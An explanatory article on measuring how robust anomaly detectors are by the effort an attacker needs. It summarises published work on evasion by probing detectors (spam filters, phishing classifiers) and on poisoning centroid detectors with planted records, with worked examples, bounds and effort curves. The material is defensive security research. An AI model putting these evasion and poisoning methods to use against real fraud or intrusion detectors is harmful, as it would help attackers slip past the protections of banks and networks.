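# Attacker effort as a measure of how robust anomaly detectors are

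## Anomaly detectors, evasion and how attacker effort is counted

An anomaly detector is a computer program that picks out data that depart from an established normal pattern. Banks use anomaly detectors on card payments to find fraud, network operators use them on traffic to find intruders, and factories use them on sensor readings to find failing machines. In fraud and intrusion, unlike in the factory, someone is usually trying to fool the detector. A thief with a stolen card, for example, can change how they spend until the payments stop looking unusual. Such changes take effort, and researchers have proposed that effort as a measure of robustness, so that a detector is more robust if an attacker needs more effort to get past it.

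### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An anomaly detector learns from training data made up mostly of normal records, then gives each new record $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how much it differs from them. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Because normal records vary, some of them also score above $\theta$, and the share that do is the false alarm rate. If 20 of 1,000 normal payments score above $\theta$, the rate is 2%.

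Raising $\theta$ prevents some of those alarms, but it also widens the range of attacks that go undetected. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) examines this trade-off for detectors that monitor computer-controlled physical processes. One threshold in the paper is set by assuming that the system's noise follows a bell curve, while the other is higher and limits false alarms whatever the noise's distribution. With the higher threshold, an attacker can push the process further from its proper state without triggering an alarm.

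Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score. In principle, a detector could estimate the density of normal data throughout the space and flag records from sparse regions. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that this takes a great deal of data when each record has many features (the numbers that describe it), and that a detector only has to decide whether one particular record lies in a sparse region. The simplest alternative is to average the training records to get a centre $c$ and score each record $x$ by its straight-line distance from that centre, $\lVert x - c \rVert$. The accepted region is then a ball, although a mathematical device called a kernel lets the same method produce much more complicated shapes.

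DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that security researchers also use for anomaly detection. It counts the training records within a fixed radius of each point, grows clusters through points with enough neighbours, and treats any point left outside the clusters as an anomaly. Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, required 30 points within a radius of 0.4 for one set of network attacks. DBSCAN gives a yes or no rather than a score, so these two settings take the place of a threshold.

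Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a record with the density around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 means the densities are similar, and a higher score means the record is more isolated than its neighbours. LOF can therefore flag a record near a tight cluster even if the same gap would be normal between records in a loose cluster. DBSCAN cannot make this distinction because it uses a single radius for the whole dataset.

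A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a smooth boundary around most of the training data. It uses a kernel to map the records into a space with many more dimensions and finds the flat surface there that best separates them from the origin. The parameter $\nu$ caps the share of training records that can fall outside the boundary.

An isolation forest builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at a random point on a random feature until every record is alone. Unusual records need fewer splits, so the score is based on the average number of splits across the trees. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress normal records into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Its score is the reconstruction error, which tends to be large for records unlike those in its training data.

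### Evasion, poisoning and the threat model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes the attack so that the detector does not flag it. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker plants chosen records so that the detector learns to accept the attack unchanged. Many detectors retrain continually because traffic and spending habits change over time, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to plant records.

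Bhargava describes a case where poisoning is a more natural choice than evasion. A thief with a stolen card wants to make one large purchase. Reducing the amount would evade the detector but defeat the purpose, so the thief would rather plant fake transactions that make a large purchase look normal. This requires what Kloft and Laskov describe as permission to append, meaning the attacker can send new data to the system but cannot alter existing data.

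A claim about attacker effort means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. One attacker may want a particular record, chosen in advance, to pass the detector, while another may want to get any attack of a certain kind past it. A third may flood the detector with junk to cause so many false alarms that its operator turns it off.

An attacker may know almost nothing about a detector or everything about it. NIST calls attackers black-box if they can at most submit records and watch the response, and white-box if they have the training data and know the model's inner workings. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the trained model exactly, arguing that anyone listening to the same network traffic can train a close copy. Whether a defender should plan on that assumption depends on the decision being made.

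The last part is the action set, the changes the attacker can make. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker only remove suspicious signs from a fake website, never add reassuring ones. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) lets the attacker try any combination of feature values. Adding actions to the set can lower the minimum effort an attack needs but never raise it, because every earlier attack is still possible.

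### Minimal evasion cost

Let $C(x, x')$ be the cost of turning an attack $x$ into an altered version $x'$, and let $A(x)$ be the versions that the action set permits. The minimal evasion cost is

$$\mathrm{MEC}(x) = \min \{\, C(x,x') : x' \in A(x),\ s(x') \le \theta \,\},$$

the lowest cost among all permitted changes that the detector accepts. If it accepts none of them, the cost is infinite. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, introduced the idea under the name minimal adversarial cost, with spam filters as their main case. Nelson and colleagues carried it over to a family of detectors that includes anomaly detectors with spherical boundaries. They replaced the minimum by the greatest lower bound, which matters when the accepted region does not contain its own edge.

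Suppose a detector accepts everything within distance 2 of a centre at $(0,0)$, and an attack has feature values $(3,4)$. The attack lies at distance 5, so it has to move at least 3 units to be accepted. The shortest route runs straight towards the centre and stops at $(1.2, 1.6)$. If the threshold rises to 3, the attack has to move only 2 units.

The answer also depends on how effort is counted. If total effort is the sum of the absolute changes in each feature, the accepted point that takes the least effort to reach is about $(1.41, 1.41)$, with an effort of 4.17. If the attack only works when the first feature stays at 3, the effort is infinite with the original threshold of 2, because no accepted point has that value. The detector and the attack are the same in all of these cases, except where the threshold changes.

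Measuring the effort needed to evade the detector gives one number per attack, and so a spread of numbers for a collection of attacks. An effort curve compares these numbers with a range of attacker budgets, where a budget is the most effort an attacker can put in. The curve shows the share of initially detected attacks that the detector still catches at each budget.

### Units of effort

Distance moved, as in the example, is the easiest unit of effort to compute. However, it ignores whether the move is possible, since no real file or payment may have the resulting feature values, and it treats every feature as equally hard to change. Researchers minimise distance largely because of earlier work on images, where people do not notice small changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that whether people notice a change need not matter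 to someone attacking a system that reads tables of records.

Lowd and Meek measure attacker effort as a weighted sum of edits, $\sum_i a_i |x_i - x_i^a|$, where $x^a$ is the version of the attack the attacker would most like to send and $a_i$ is the weight on changing feature $i$. A spammer can drop most words with little loss, but dropping the product's name spoils the advertisement, so that word gets a high weight. Nelson and colleagues also allow an infinite weight for a feature that must not change.

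Allagan and colleagues score the effort of each change by how long it takes to have effect. Something a phisher can do within a day counts as one unit, and something that takes weeks, such as building up a domain's reputation, counts as four. They argue that their main conclusions depend on how the scores rank rather than on their exact values. Adding up the scores still leaves out the work of discovering which edits will get past the detector.

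Counting probes measures part of an attacker's effort. A probe is a record the attacker submits to see whether the detector flags it. For example, a spammer can open an account with a public email service and send test messages to it. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 probes to evade a classifier. This count does not measure how much of the original attack remains after the changes needed to evade detection. It also leaves out the risk that the probes expose the attacker. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this risk but set it aside because they were looking for the best possible attack.

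For poisoning, the usual unit is the number of poisoned records. Suppose the centre in the example averages 100 records, and each new record pulls it a hundredth of the way towards itself, which is one of the updating rules that Kloft and Laskov consider. A planted record on the edge of the accepted circle then shifts the centre by 0.02. If no honest data arrive in between, 150 planted records move the centre the 3 units needed for the detector to accept the original attack unaltered. The count omits the price of getting each record in, which might be nothing for a web request or the price of a real purchase on an account in a false name.

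Computing time matters when the attacker has to check that an altered attack still works. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), a program repeatedly alters a malicious file and runs each candidate to see whether it still does harm, which takes about 45 seconds per run. Computing time doesn't include the work of writing the program. Human hours can include it, but an expert's hour and a novice's hour are hardly equivalent, and a tool that took months to write may then take only minutes to run.

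Several of these can be measured in money, and *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data* allows costs to be given in dollars. There is no obvious way to do this for things without a market price, such as the risk of arrest. Another measure is the payoff given up, which is the value an attack loses by being disguised. Lowd and Meek mention the card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases to stay undetected. That loss may well decide whether the fraud is worth committing, but it does not include the work of finding the disguise.

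The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of detectors by robustness. Say attack A takes 20 probes of the detector and 400 runs to check that the file still works, while attack B takes 200 probes and 40 runs. Counted in probes, A takes a tenth of the effort of B. Counted in computing time at 45 seconds a run, A takes five hours and B takes half an hour. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* gives one possible cost function that adds the number of probes, half the number of runs and a hundredth of the number of alterations. Under that function, A and B tie if they need equally many alterations. If A is the attack that evades one detector with the least effort and B is the equivalent for another, which detector is more robust depends on the unit chosen.

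### Least effort and usual effort

A detector can catch every recorded attack and still be easy to evade. The people behind those attacks faced a different detector, or none, so they had no reason to tailor their attacks to this one. In the example, detectors with thresholds of 4.9 and 2 both flag the attack at distance 5, but evading the first takes a move of only 0.1, compared with 3 for the second.

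Allagan and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on a public collection of 11,055 websites. They trained four classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both phishing and legitimate sites and so are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. Given one unaltered phishing site and one unaltered legitimate site at random, each classifier rated the phishing site as more suspicious at least 97.9% of the time. The researchers then took 300 phishing sites that all four had caught and computed the minimal evasion cost of each. The median was 2 for every classifier, which is enough to change one surface feature, such as the look of the site's security certificate, from suspicious to legitimate. Because the researchers estimated the cost of each change themselves, the result is strong evidence that high accuracy does not guarantee a high evasion cost, but weaker evidence about how much effort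 phishers actually spend.

Kloft and Laskov go further and argue that no experiment can establish security, because experiments measure what happens on average and security depends on what could happen. They want proofs instead, but concede that a proof covers only a specific attack on a specific algorithm.

The minimal evasion cost, which is the least effort an attacker confined to the action set needs to evade the detector, is a different measurement from the effort of a typical attack. The effort of a typical attack depends on what real attackers know and which tricks they think of. They may spend far more effort than the minimum because they never find the easiest route, or less than the computed figure because they do something the analyst left out of the action set. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did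 not use optimisation.

Least effort and usual effort can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose one detector can be evaded with a single obscure edit that nobody tries, and another only with three edits that every phisher routinely makes. The second is more robust as measured by least effort, but the first stops more actual phishers. Whether the effort needed for evasion is a sound measure of robustness therefore depends on how much least effort and usual effort differ in practice, and on which of them matters for the defender's decision.

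The phrase "worst case" is ambiguous because authors use it for both the defender's worst case and the attacker's. When NIST writes of testing a system against worst-case adversaries, it means attackers with full knowledge, which is the defender's worst case. Bhargava uses the phrase for the attack that takes the most effort, which is to hide an anomaly from LOF by planting a full set of fake neighbours around it, 20 in Bhargava's experiments. A cleverer attacker tries to do it with less effort. Nelson and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their "worst-case adversary" may probe anything, and their "worst-case query complexity" is the largest number of probes a search could take. So a worst case of 20 poisoned records may mean that 20 are always enough, or that no attacker can succeed with fewer. Below, a "worst-case attack" is the worst one for the defender within the threat model,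 and where effort is the measure, it is the attack that needs the least effort.

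## What can be proved about the effort an attacker needs

Anyone who knows a detector exactly can compute the minimal evasion cost of an attack, as in the example with the accepted circle around $(0,0)$. An attacker who does not know the boundary must search for it by submitting records as probes. Some theorems address how many probes it takes to find a disguise whose evasion cost is close to the minimum. Others give the number of planted records a poisoning attack needs, but only for the centroid detector, which scores a record by its distance from the average of the training data.

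### Looking for a cheap disguise

In Lowd and Meek's problem, the attacker starts with one record that the detector flags and one that it accepts. They can submit any other record and see the verdict, and they know the cost of each possible disguise. They succeed when they find an accepted record whose cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision they want. Lowd and Meek treat the task as feasible if the number of probes grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features $d$, such as $d^2$. A polynomial can still be large, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential such as $2^d$.

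The attacker's basic tool is binary search. In the earlier example, the attack is at $(3,4)$ and the detector accepts records within a circle of radius 2. If the attacker also has an accepted record at $(1.5,-1)$, the straight segment between the two records is 5.22 units long and crosses the boundary once. The attacker first probes the midpoint, $(2.25, 1.5)$, which lies 2.70 from the centre and is flagged. The boundary must therefore be in the half nearer the accepted record. The attacker then probes the middle of that half, $(1.875, 0.25)$, which lies 1.89 from the centre and passes. The boundary must be between these two probes, in a quarter of the original segment. Each further probe halves the remaining interval, so ten halvings locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the segment, or about 0.005 units.

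The search ends near $(1.94, 0.48)$, which is 3.68 units from the original attack. The closest disguise, at $(1.2, 1.6)$, is 3 units away. More halvings would not close this 23% gap, because binary search only finds where one line crosses the boundary. The attacker chose this line because they happened to have an accepted record at the end of it. They still have to learn in which direction the boundary is closest.

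Lowd and Meek solve this for linear classifiers, which flag a record when a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The attacker changes the flagged record into the accepted one, one feature at a time, and stops when the classifier's output flips. This takes at most one probe per feature and yields two records that differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Binary search between them finds a point next to the boundary. The attacker then measures how far each of the other features has to change from that point to flip the output, which reveals the feature's weight. If the effort of a disguise is a weighted sum of changes, the disguise that takes the least effort alters only one feature, the one with the most weight per unit of effort.

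Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message, tries undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, keeps any result that still passes, and repeats until no such step works.

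To measure how many probes this takes, Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Their simulated attacker could add or remove words from a list of 23,000. The median successful run took 261,000 probes and changed 23 words against the first filter, and took 119,000 probes and changed 10 words against the second. With a list of only 1,000 common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000 probes. No disguised message had more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changed words. But 16.3% of the runs against the first filter and 27.6% against the second failed at the start, because the attacker found no single word in the two messages that changed the verdict. A real spammer would probably need fewer probes, since Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse and say that knowledge of spam can reduce the number considerably.

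None of this works for every possible detector. Lowd and Meek describe a detector that accepts exactly two records, one more useful to the attacker than the other. An attacker who knows only the less useful record can find the other only by luck or by trying everything, and with 50 yes-or-no features there are about $10^{15}$ records to try. A useful theorem therefore has to assume something about the shape of the accepted region.

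### Detectors with a convex region

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nelson and colleagues study detectors for which either the accepted region or the flagged region is convex. The centroid detector qualifies because its accepted region is a ball, whereas a detector that accepts two separate clusters generally does not.

The easier case is when the flagged region is convex and the cost is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature. The disguises that cost at most $C$ then form a diamond around the original attack. With $d$ features, the diamond has $2d$ corners, each reached by raising or lowering one feature until the cost is $C$. If the detector flags every corner, convexity implies that it flags the whole diamond, so the minimum cost is more than $C$. If any corner passes, the minimum is at most $C$. Up to $2d$ probes therefore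 show whether the minimum cost is more than $C$, and the attacker can narrow down the minimum by binary search on $C$.

Because the attacker wants a given relative precision, each new $C$ is the geometric mean of the current lower and upper bounds. If the bounds start at $C_{\text{low}}$ and $C_{\text{high}}$, the number of rounds is

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C_{\text{high}}/C_{\text{low}})}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil .$$

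If the minimum is somewhere between 1 and 16, nine rounds find it to within 1%, and twelve to within 0.1%. Because greater precision takes only a few more rounds, the number of features matters more. The whole search takes at most $2dL$ probes for $d$ features and $L$ rounds, or 1,800 for 100 features and nine rounds.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a shorter version of the same work, gives a method that uses fewer probes. The attacker takes several steps along one direction before checking the others, and drops any direction that can no longer contain the corner that needs the smallest change. With about $\sqrt{L}$ steps at a time, the attacker needs at most $L + (2\lceil\sqrt{L}\rceil + 1)\,2d$ probes, or 1,409 in the same example. The longer paper also proves that any method needs at least as many probes as the larger of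 $d$ and $L$, here 100, to guarantee success.

For the centroid detector, the accepted region is convex rather than the flagged region, so checking corners no longer works. When effort is the sum of the changes, the disguise that takes the least effort in the example changes both features, with an effort of 4.17. An attacker who probed the four corners of the diamond for $C = 4.5$ would find all of them flagged and wrongly conclude that nothing inside could pass.

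Nelson and colleagues use a random search for this case. The attacker starts from the known accepted record and moves at random through the accepted region, probing to stay inside it, until they have a good sample of accepted records. If one of them costs at most $C$, the round ends. If not, the attacker cuts the region in two through the average of the sample and keeps the side that could contain lower-cost records. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the volume. Eventually the attacker either finds a record that costs at most $C$ or has so little of the region left that almost certainly no such record exists. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of probes grows as $d^5$, which is 100,000 for 10 features and 10 billion for 100. This counts as efficient in theory, but few attackers could submit 10 billion records.

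That figure is for an attacker who knows only that the accepted region is convex. An attacker who knows that it is a ball can get in with far fewer probes. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ points on a sphere's surface determine the sphere, as long as they do not all lie in one hyperplane. The attacker can then calculate the centre and move straight towards it, which is the shortest way in. With 100 features and ten binary-search probes to locate each point, this takes about 1,000 probes, if small errors in locating the points do not matter. Knowing the type of detector can therefore help the attacker far more than a better search method.

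The cost function also changes the answer. At one extreme, Lowd and Meek point out, every accepted record costs the same, and the attacker needs no probes at all because the record they already have is optimal. At the other, the flagged region is convex and the cost is straight-line distance. The disguises within a given cost then form a ball, and it takes an enormous number of probes to rule out a gap somewhere near its surface. Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case any method needs at least

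$$\left( \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1} \right)^{(d-2)/2}$$

probes, provided that the attacker's starting bounds on the cost are looser than the precision they want. For 100 features this is about $10^{37}$ probes to get within 10% of the minimum, and about 1.3 million to get within a factor of two. An attacker who can accept slightly more than ten times the minimum cost is back to probing the same 200 corners as before.

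This barrier protects less than it seems to, because the attacker starts with an accepted record and needs $10^{37}$ probes only to find a nearly optimal disguise. An adequate disguise may be easy to find. The result also does not apply to the centroid detector, since the random search for convex accepted regions works equally well with straight-line distance.

### Why evasion can be cheaper than reconstruction

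An attacker does not always have to learn a detector's whole boundary to find the smallest change that crosses it. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers with continuous features does learn the whole boundary, which is feasible because a linear boundary has only one weight per feature and a threshold. But Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that the number of probes needed to learn an arbitrary convex region grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, learning the region is infeasible, while the search over corners needs at most 1,409 probes.

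Evading a detector requires less knowledge than reconstructing it. After any series of probes, many possible detectors would have given the same verdicts. To reconstruct the detector, an attacker has to keep probing until the remaining candidates agree nearly everywhere. To evade it, the attacker needs only one record that, for every remaining candidate, avoids detection with nearly the smallest possible change to the original attack, even if the candidates disagree elsewhere. The search over corners locates the boundary only near a few lines through the original attack. Lowd and Meek's spam attack similarly finds a message that changes the original at most twice as much as necessary, without establishing which words the filter uses. A defender therefore cannot assume that a detector is hard to evade because it is hard to copy.

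Some of the assumptions behind these results are easy to relax. An attacker who starts without an accepted record can look for one by probing at 2, 4, 16 and then 256 times a known lower bound on the cost, and so on, until something passes. A feature that must not change can be left out of the search. Other assumptions matter more. The attacker has to know which features the detector uses and be able to submit any combination of their values. A real spammer has to send an actual email, and Nelson and colleagues say that finding an email with given feature values is generally hard. They also assume that the detector gives consistent verdicts and does not retrain during the attack, and they leave open whether the search would still be feasible against a detector that learns from the probes.

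### Moving the centre with planted records

Retraining a detector may hinder attackers who probe it, but it also gives attackers a chance to poison its training data. Kloft and Laskov analyse poisoning in four steps. They specify how the detector learns and what the attacker wants and knows, add any limits on the attacker, find the best possible attack, and calculate how much that attack can achieve.

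Take a centroid detector with centre $c$ and radius $r$, trained on $n$ records. When it accepts a new record $x$ and gives it a weight of $1/n$, the centre moves to

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c).$$

The detector learns only from records it accepts, so $x$ can be at most $r$ from $c$. The attacker moves the centre furthest towards the attack by planting $x$ where the line from the centre to the attack crosses the edge of the ball. This moves the centre by $r/n$.

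Let $D$ be the total distance the centre moves, measured in radii. An attack at distance $\delta$ from the original centre passes once $D$ reaches $\delta/r - 1$. In the example, the attack is at distance 5 and the radius $r$ is 2, so the centre has to move 1.5 radii.

If the detector keeps all its past data, each new record counts for slightly less than the one before. The first planted record moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$, the second by $r/(n+2)$, and so on. After $i$ planted records,

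$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \ge n\,(e^D - 1).$$

Nelson and Joseph first obtained this exponential result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof. For $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre two radii takes at least 6,389 planted records, and moving it five radii takes at least about 147,400. The bound is nearly exact, since computing the sum term by term gives 6,393 for two radii. In the running example, with 100 training records, the attacker needs about 350.

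The attacker may also run short of time. If the detector retrains in batches, no record in a batch can be more than one radius ahead of the current centre, so the batch's average can't be either. Moving the centre five radii therefore takes at least five retrainings, however many records the attacker plants. If the detector retrains once a day, someone might notice the attack during those five days.

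### When the detector forgets old data

Retraining is meant to help a detector adapt to new traffic, but a detector that keeps all its data can hardly adapt once it holds years of old traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore study detectors that learn from a fixed number $n$ of records and discard one whenever they add another. The effort an attacker needs depends on which record the detector discards.

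The simplest rule stores only the centre and removes one record's worth of the average each time, so every planted record has weight $1/n$ and moves the centre by $r/n$. After $i$ planted records $D = i/n$ exactly, so moving the centre by $D$ radii takes $nD$ records. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving it two radii takes 2,000 records and moving it five takes 5,000. If the detector discards a random record instead, the formula holds on average, but a single attack may take somewhat more or fewer records. It holds on average because a randomly chosen record lies at the centre on average.

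For a detector that discards its oldest record, probably the most natural rule, the growth is still linear, but the attack takes fewer than $nD$ records. Kloft and Laskov argue that the same result applies because the attacker's moves do not affect which record is removed. But the oldest record lies behind the moving centre, so removing it pushes the centre further forward. Suppose the centre advances steadily by $v$ per planted record. On average, the records in the window were added when the centre was $vn/2$ further back, and each was then $r$ ahead of it. Their average has to equal the present centre, so $vn/2 = r$ and $v = 2r/n$. In the long run, the attacker needs only about half as many records as the formula gives.

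| Distance the centre moves, with $n = 1{,}000$ | All data kept | Average removed | Oldest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 | about 166 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 | about 2,670 |

The last rule discards whichever old record is closest to the new one, which keeps the window varied. Kloft and Laskov have no exact formula for this rule, so they simulated the attack on 100 records drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with between 2 and 100 features. At each step, their attacker computed which old record to replace, and with what, to move the centre furthest. The centre again moved linearly over 500 planted records. With few features, the attack made about as little progress as against a detector that keeps everything. With many features, it was faster than against the rule that removes the average. The simulated attacker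 planned only one step ahead, so one that planned further might do better.

### Capping the attacker's share of traffic

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. On a working system honest records keep arriving as well, and they pull the centre back. Suppose each new record is the attacker's with probability $\nu$ and honest otherwise, and the detector removes the average. A planted record moves the centre forward by $r/n$. An honest record lies at the original centre on average, so once the centre has moved $D$ radii, it pulls the centre back by $Dr/n$. The two forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$. Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected movement after $i$ records, honest and planted together, is

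$$E(D_i) = \left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\right)\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

which never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$.

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre only 0.053 radii on average, however long they continue. To move it $D$ radii, they need a share of at least $D/(1+D)$, which is 60% for the attack in the running example and two-thirds for a movement of two radii. This limit protects the detector much better than the exponential bound, which an attacker with enough records can always overcome. It also changes the unit of effort from a number of records to a share of the traffic. Because the limit applies to the average, a lucky run of planted records could move the centre a little further, but Kloft and Laskov show that this variation shrinks towards zero as $n$ and the number of records grow.

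This calculation assumes that the detector goes on learning from every honest record, even those that fall outside the ball once it has moved. In practice it would reject them, and they would no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarm rate. If it rises above a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The expected movement is then at most

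$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 5% of the traffic and a limit of 0.5% on false alarms, this is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. With a limit of 2.5%, it rises to 0.080. The proof also assumes that honest records are spread symmetrically around the original centre and that their distribution does not change. This last assumption is awkward because changing traffic is the reason to retrain.

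### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They used Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, to generate 69 attacks from 20 classes. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, and set the detector's radius so that it raised a false alarm on 0.1% of normal requests.

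In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector kept a window of 250 requests, and each new request replaced the one nearest to it. The researchers took one attack from each class and planted requests until the detector accepted the attack. This took between 0 and 35% of the window size, or at most about 88 planted requests. The centre moved about half as fast as it would have if the detector had removed the average instead. Kloft and Laskov had expected the two speeds to be similar, and attribute the difference to the approximations needed to turn ideal points into actual strings of bytes. Their method joins pieces of existing requests, which makes the planted requests long and therefore conspicuous.

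These numbers confirm that poisoning is practical, but they hardly help to distinguish the linear law from the exponential one. In a later test with 1,000 training requests, the typical attack in every class lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Moving the centre that far takes 180 records if the detector removes the average and 197 if it keeps everything (first row of the table). Keeping all data therefore makes almost no difference against these attacks, although it makes an enormous difference against an attack five radii away. The attacks may have been so close to the boundary partly because the researchers had altered them to share the common features of normal requests, so that they differed only in their malicious content. An attacker can do the same, and the exponential law would then give a defender little protection.

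Capping the attacker's share of traffic is more effective. Kloft and Laskov calculated from the distances, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii, that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. They checked this by simulating one attack, against Microsoft's web server, on a detector that removes the average. The predicted minimum share was 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, so the formula was accurate to within about a percentage point in this case.

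An attacker whose share of the traffic is near the minimum also has to wait longer. At 16% of the traffic and with a window of 1,000, the formula gives about 3,340 requests before the attack passes, about 535 of them planted. With full control of the new data, 179 requests would be enough.

How hard it is to supply 15% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov expect it to take extreme effort on highly visible sites, though they give no figures. On a site with 10 million honest requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 1.8 million. On a site with 1,000, about 180 would be enough, and a home computer could send them in minutes. The theorem therefore guarantees the larger site far more protection, even if the two sites use identical detectors.

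### Who the bounds apply to

A lower bound on effort guarantees the defender that no attacker within the threat model can succeed with less. An upper bound comes from an attack that works, and shows only that the least effort is no higher. For a centroid detector that keeps all its data, $n(e^D-1)$ is a lower bound. The value $nD$ is both a lower and an upper bound for a detector that removes the average, but only an upper bound for one that discards its oldest record, because the attacker can then succeed with about half that effort. The simulations of the nearest-record rule also give only upper bounds. The minimum share of traffic is a lower bound that holds on average.

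Lowd and Meek's methods, the search over corners, and the random search all give upper bounds on the number of probes an attacker needs. The lower bounds, including the exponential one, hold for the convex detector that is hardest to search, so a particular bank's or network's detector may be much easier.

The bounds on the two kinds of effort make opposite assumptions about what the attacker knows. Kloft and Laskov assume that the poisoner knows everything about the detector. Their lower bounds therefore hold for attackers who know less, but their upper bounds may not, because such an attacker cannot tell exactly where the edge of the ball is. The lower bounds on probes assume that the attacker learns about the boundary only from the detector's verdicts. An attacker who obtains the model, or trains a good copy on similar data, can work out a disguise without probing, so theorems about probes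 do not apply.

Later work on poisoning assumes that the attacker knows less. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (2016) proves that an attacker who injects data without seeing the training set or knowing anything about its distribution can still limit how well a system learns. The result concerns machine learning in general and does not give the number of records needed to poison an anomaly detector. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on secrecy, at least against an attacker who only wants to make the detector worse. Getting one chosen attack accepted is a more specific goal and may well require more knowledge.

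The poisoning formulas depend on the centre being a plain average, so they do not apply to DBSCAN, local outlier factor or the one-class SVM. The evidence for those three methods in later sections comes from experiments.

*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers learners other than centroid detectors. Its attacker can replace each training example with probability $p$, much as Kloft and Laskov's attacker supplies each new record with probability $\nu$. The replacements must have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal them. Earlier work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that such an attacker can make a learner more likely to err on one chosen example. Capping the attacker's share therefore limits the damage but does not eliminate it. For the centroid detector, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can still expect to get any attack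 accepted that lies less than 0.053 radii outside the boundary.

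## How effort curves are built and when they can be compared

For most detectors in use, no one has proved how much effort it takes to evade them. Researchers instead take a sample of attacks, search for the disguise that takes the least effort for each one, and plot the results as an effort curve. The curve depends on the sample, the threshold and the search as well as on the detector, so two detectors can have different curves for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to evade.

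### Building the curve

The evaluator sets the thresholds first, because lowering a threshold makes almost any detector harder to evade, as it did with the accepted circle. Nobody could evade a detector that flags everything, but it would be useless. The evaluator chooses one false alarm rate, such as 1%, and sets each threshold so that the detector flags that share of unseen normal records. The thresholds will differ because the detectors' scores are on different scales. DBSCAN has no threshold, so the evaluator has to retrain it with different settings until its false alarm rate is close to the chosen one.

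Next, the evaluator collects attacks and keeps those that the detector flags without any disguise, since the others already evade it. The action set and the effort assigned to each change must be the same for every detector. The evaluator then searches for the disguise that takes the least effort for each attack, up to a maximum budget $b_{\max}$. If the search finds none, the attack stays in the sample with its effort recorded as more than $b_{\max}$. It also helps to record whether the search tried every permitted disguise within the budget or ran out of time, because only an exhaustive search proves that no such disguise evades the detector.

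For $n$ attacks $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the effort curve is

$$S(b) = \frac{\text{number of attacks with } \mathrm{MEC}(x_i) > b}{n},$$

which starts at 100% and falls in steps.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, flag the same ten attacks. Four of the attacks take 1 unit of effort each to disguise from A, and the other six take 9 each. All ten take 4 units each to disguise from B. An attacker limited to 2 units per attack gets four attacks past A and none past B. If the limit is 5 units, the attacker still gets only four past A but gets all ten past B.

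### Reducing the curve to one number

People who compare many detectors usually want one number for each. Common choices are the minimum effort, the median effort, the area under the effort curve and the share of attacks that never evade detection. The choice can greatly affect how detectors compare.

| | Detector A | Detector B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still detected at budget 2 | 60% | 100% | B |
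| Still detected at budget 5 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Minimum cost | 1 | 4 | B |
| Median cost | 9 | 4 | A |
| Area up to budget 5 | 0.68 | 0.80 | B |
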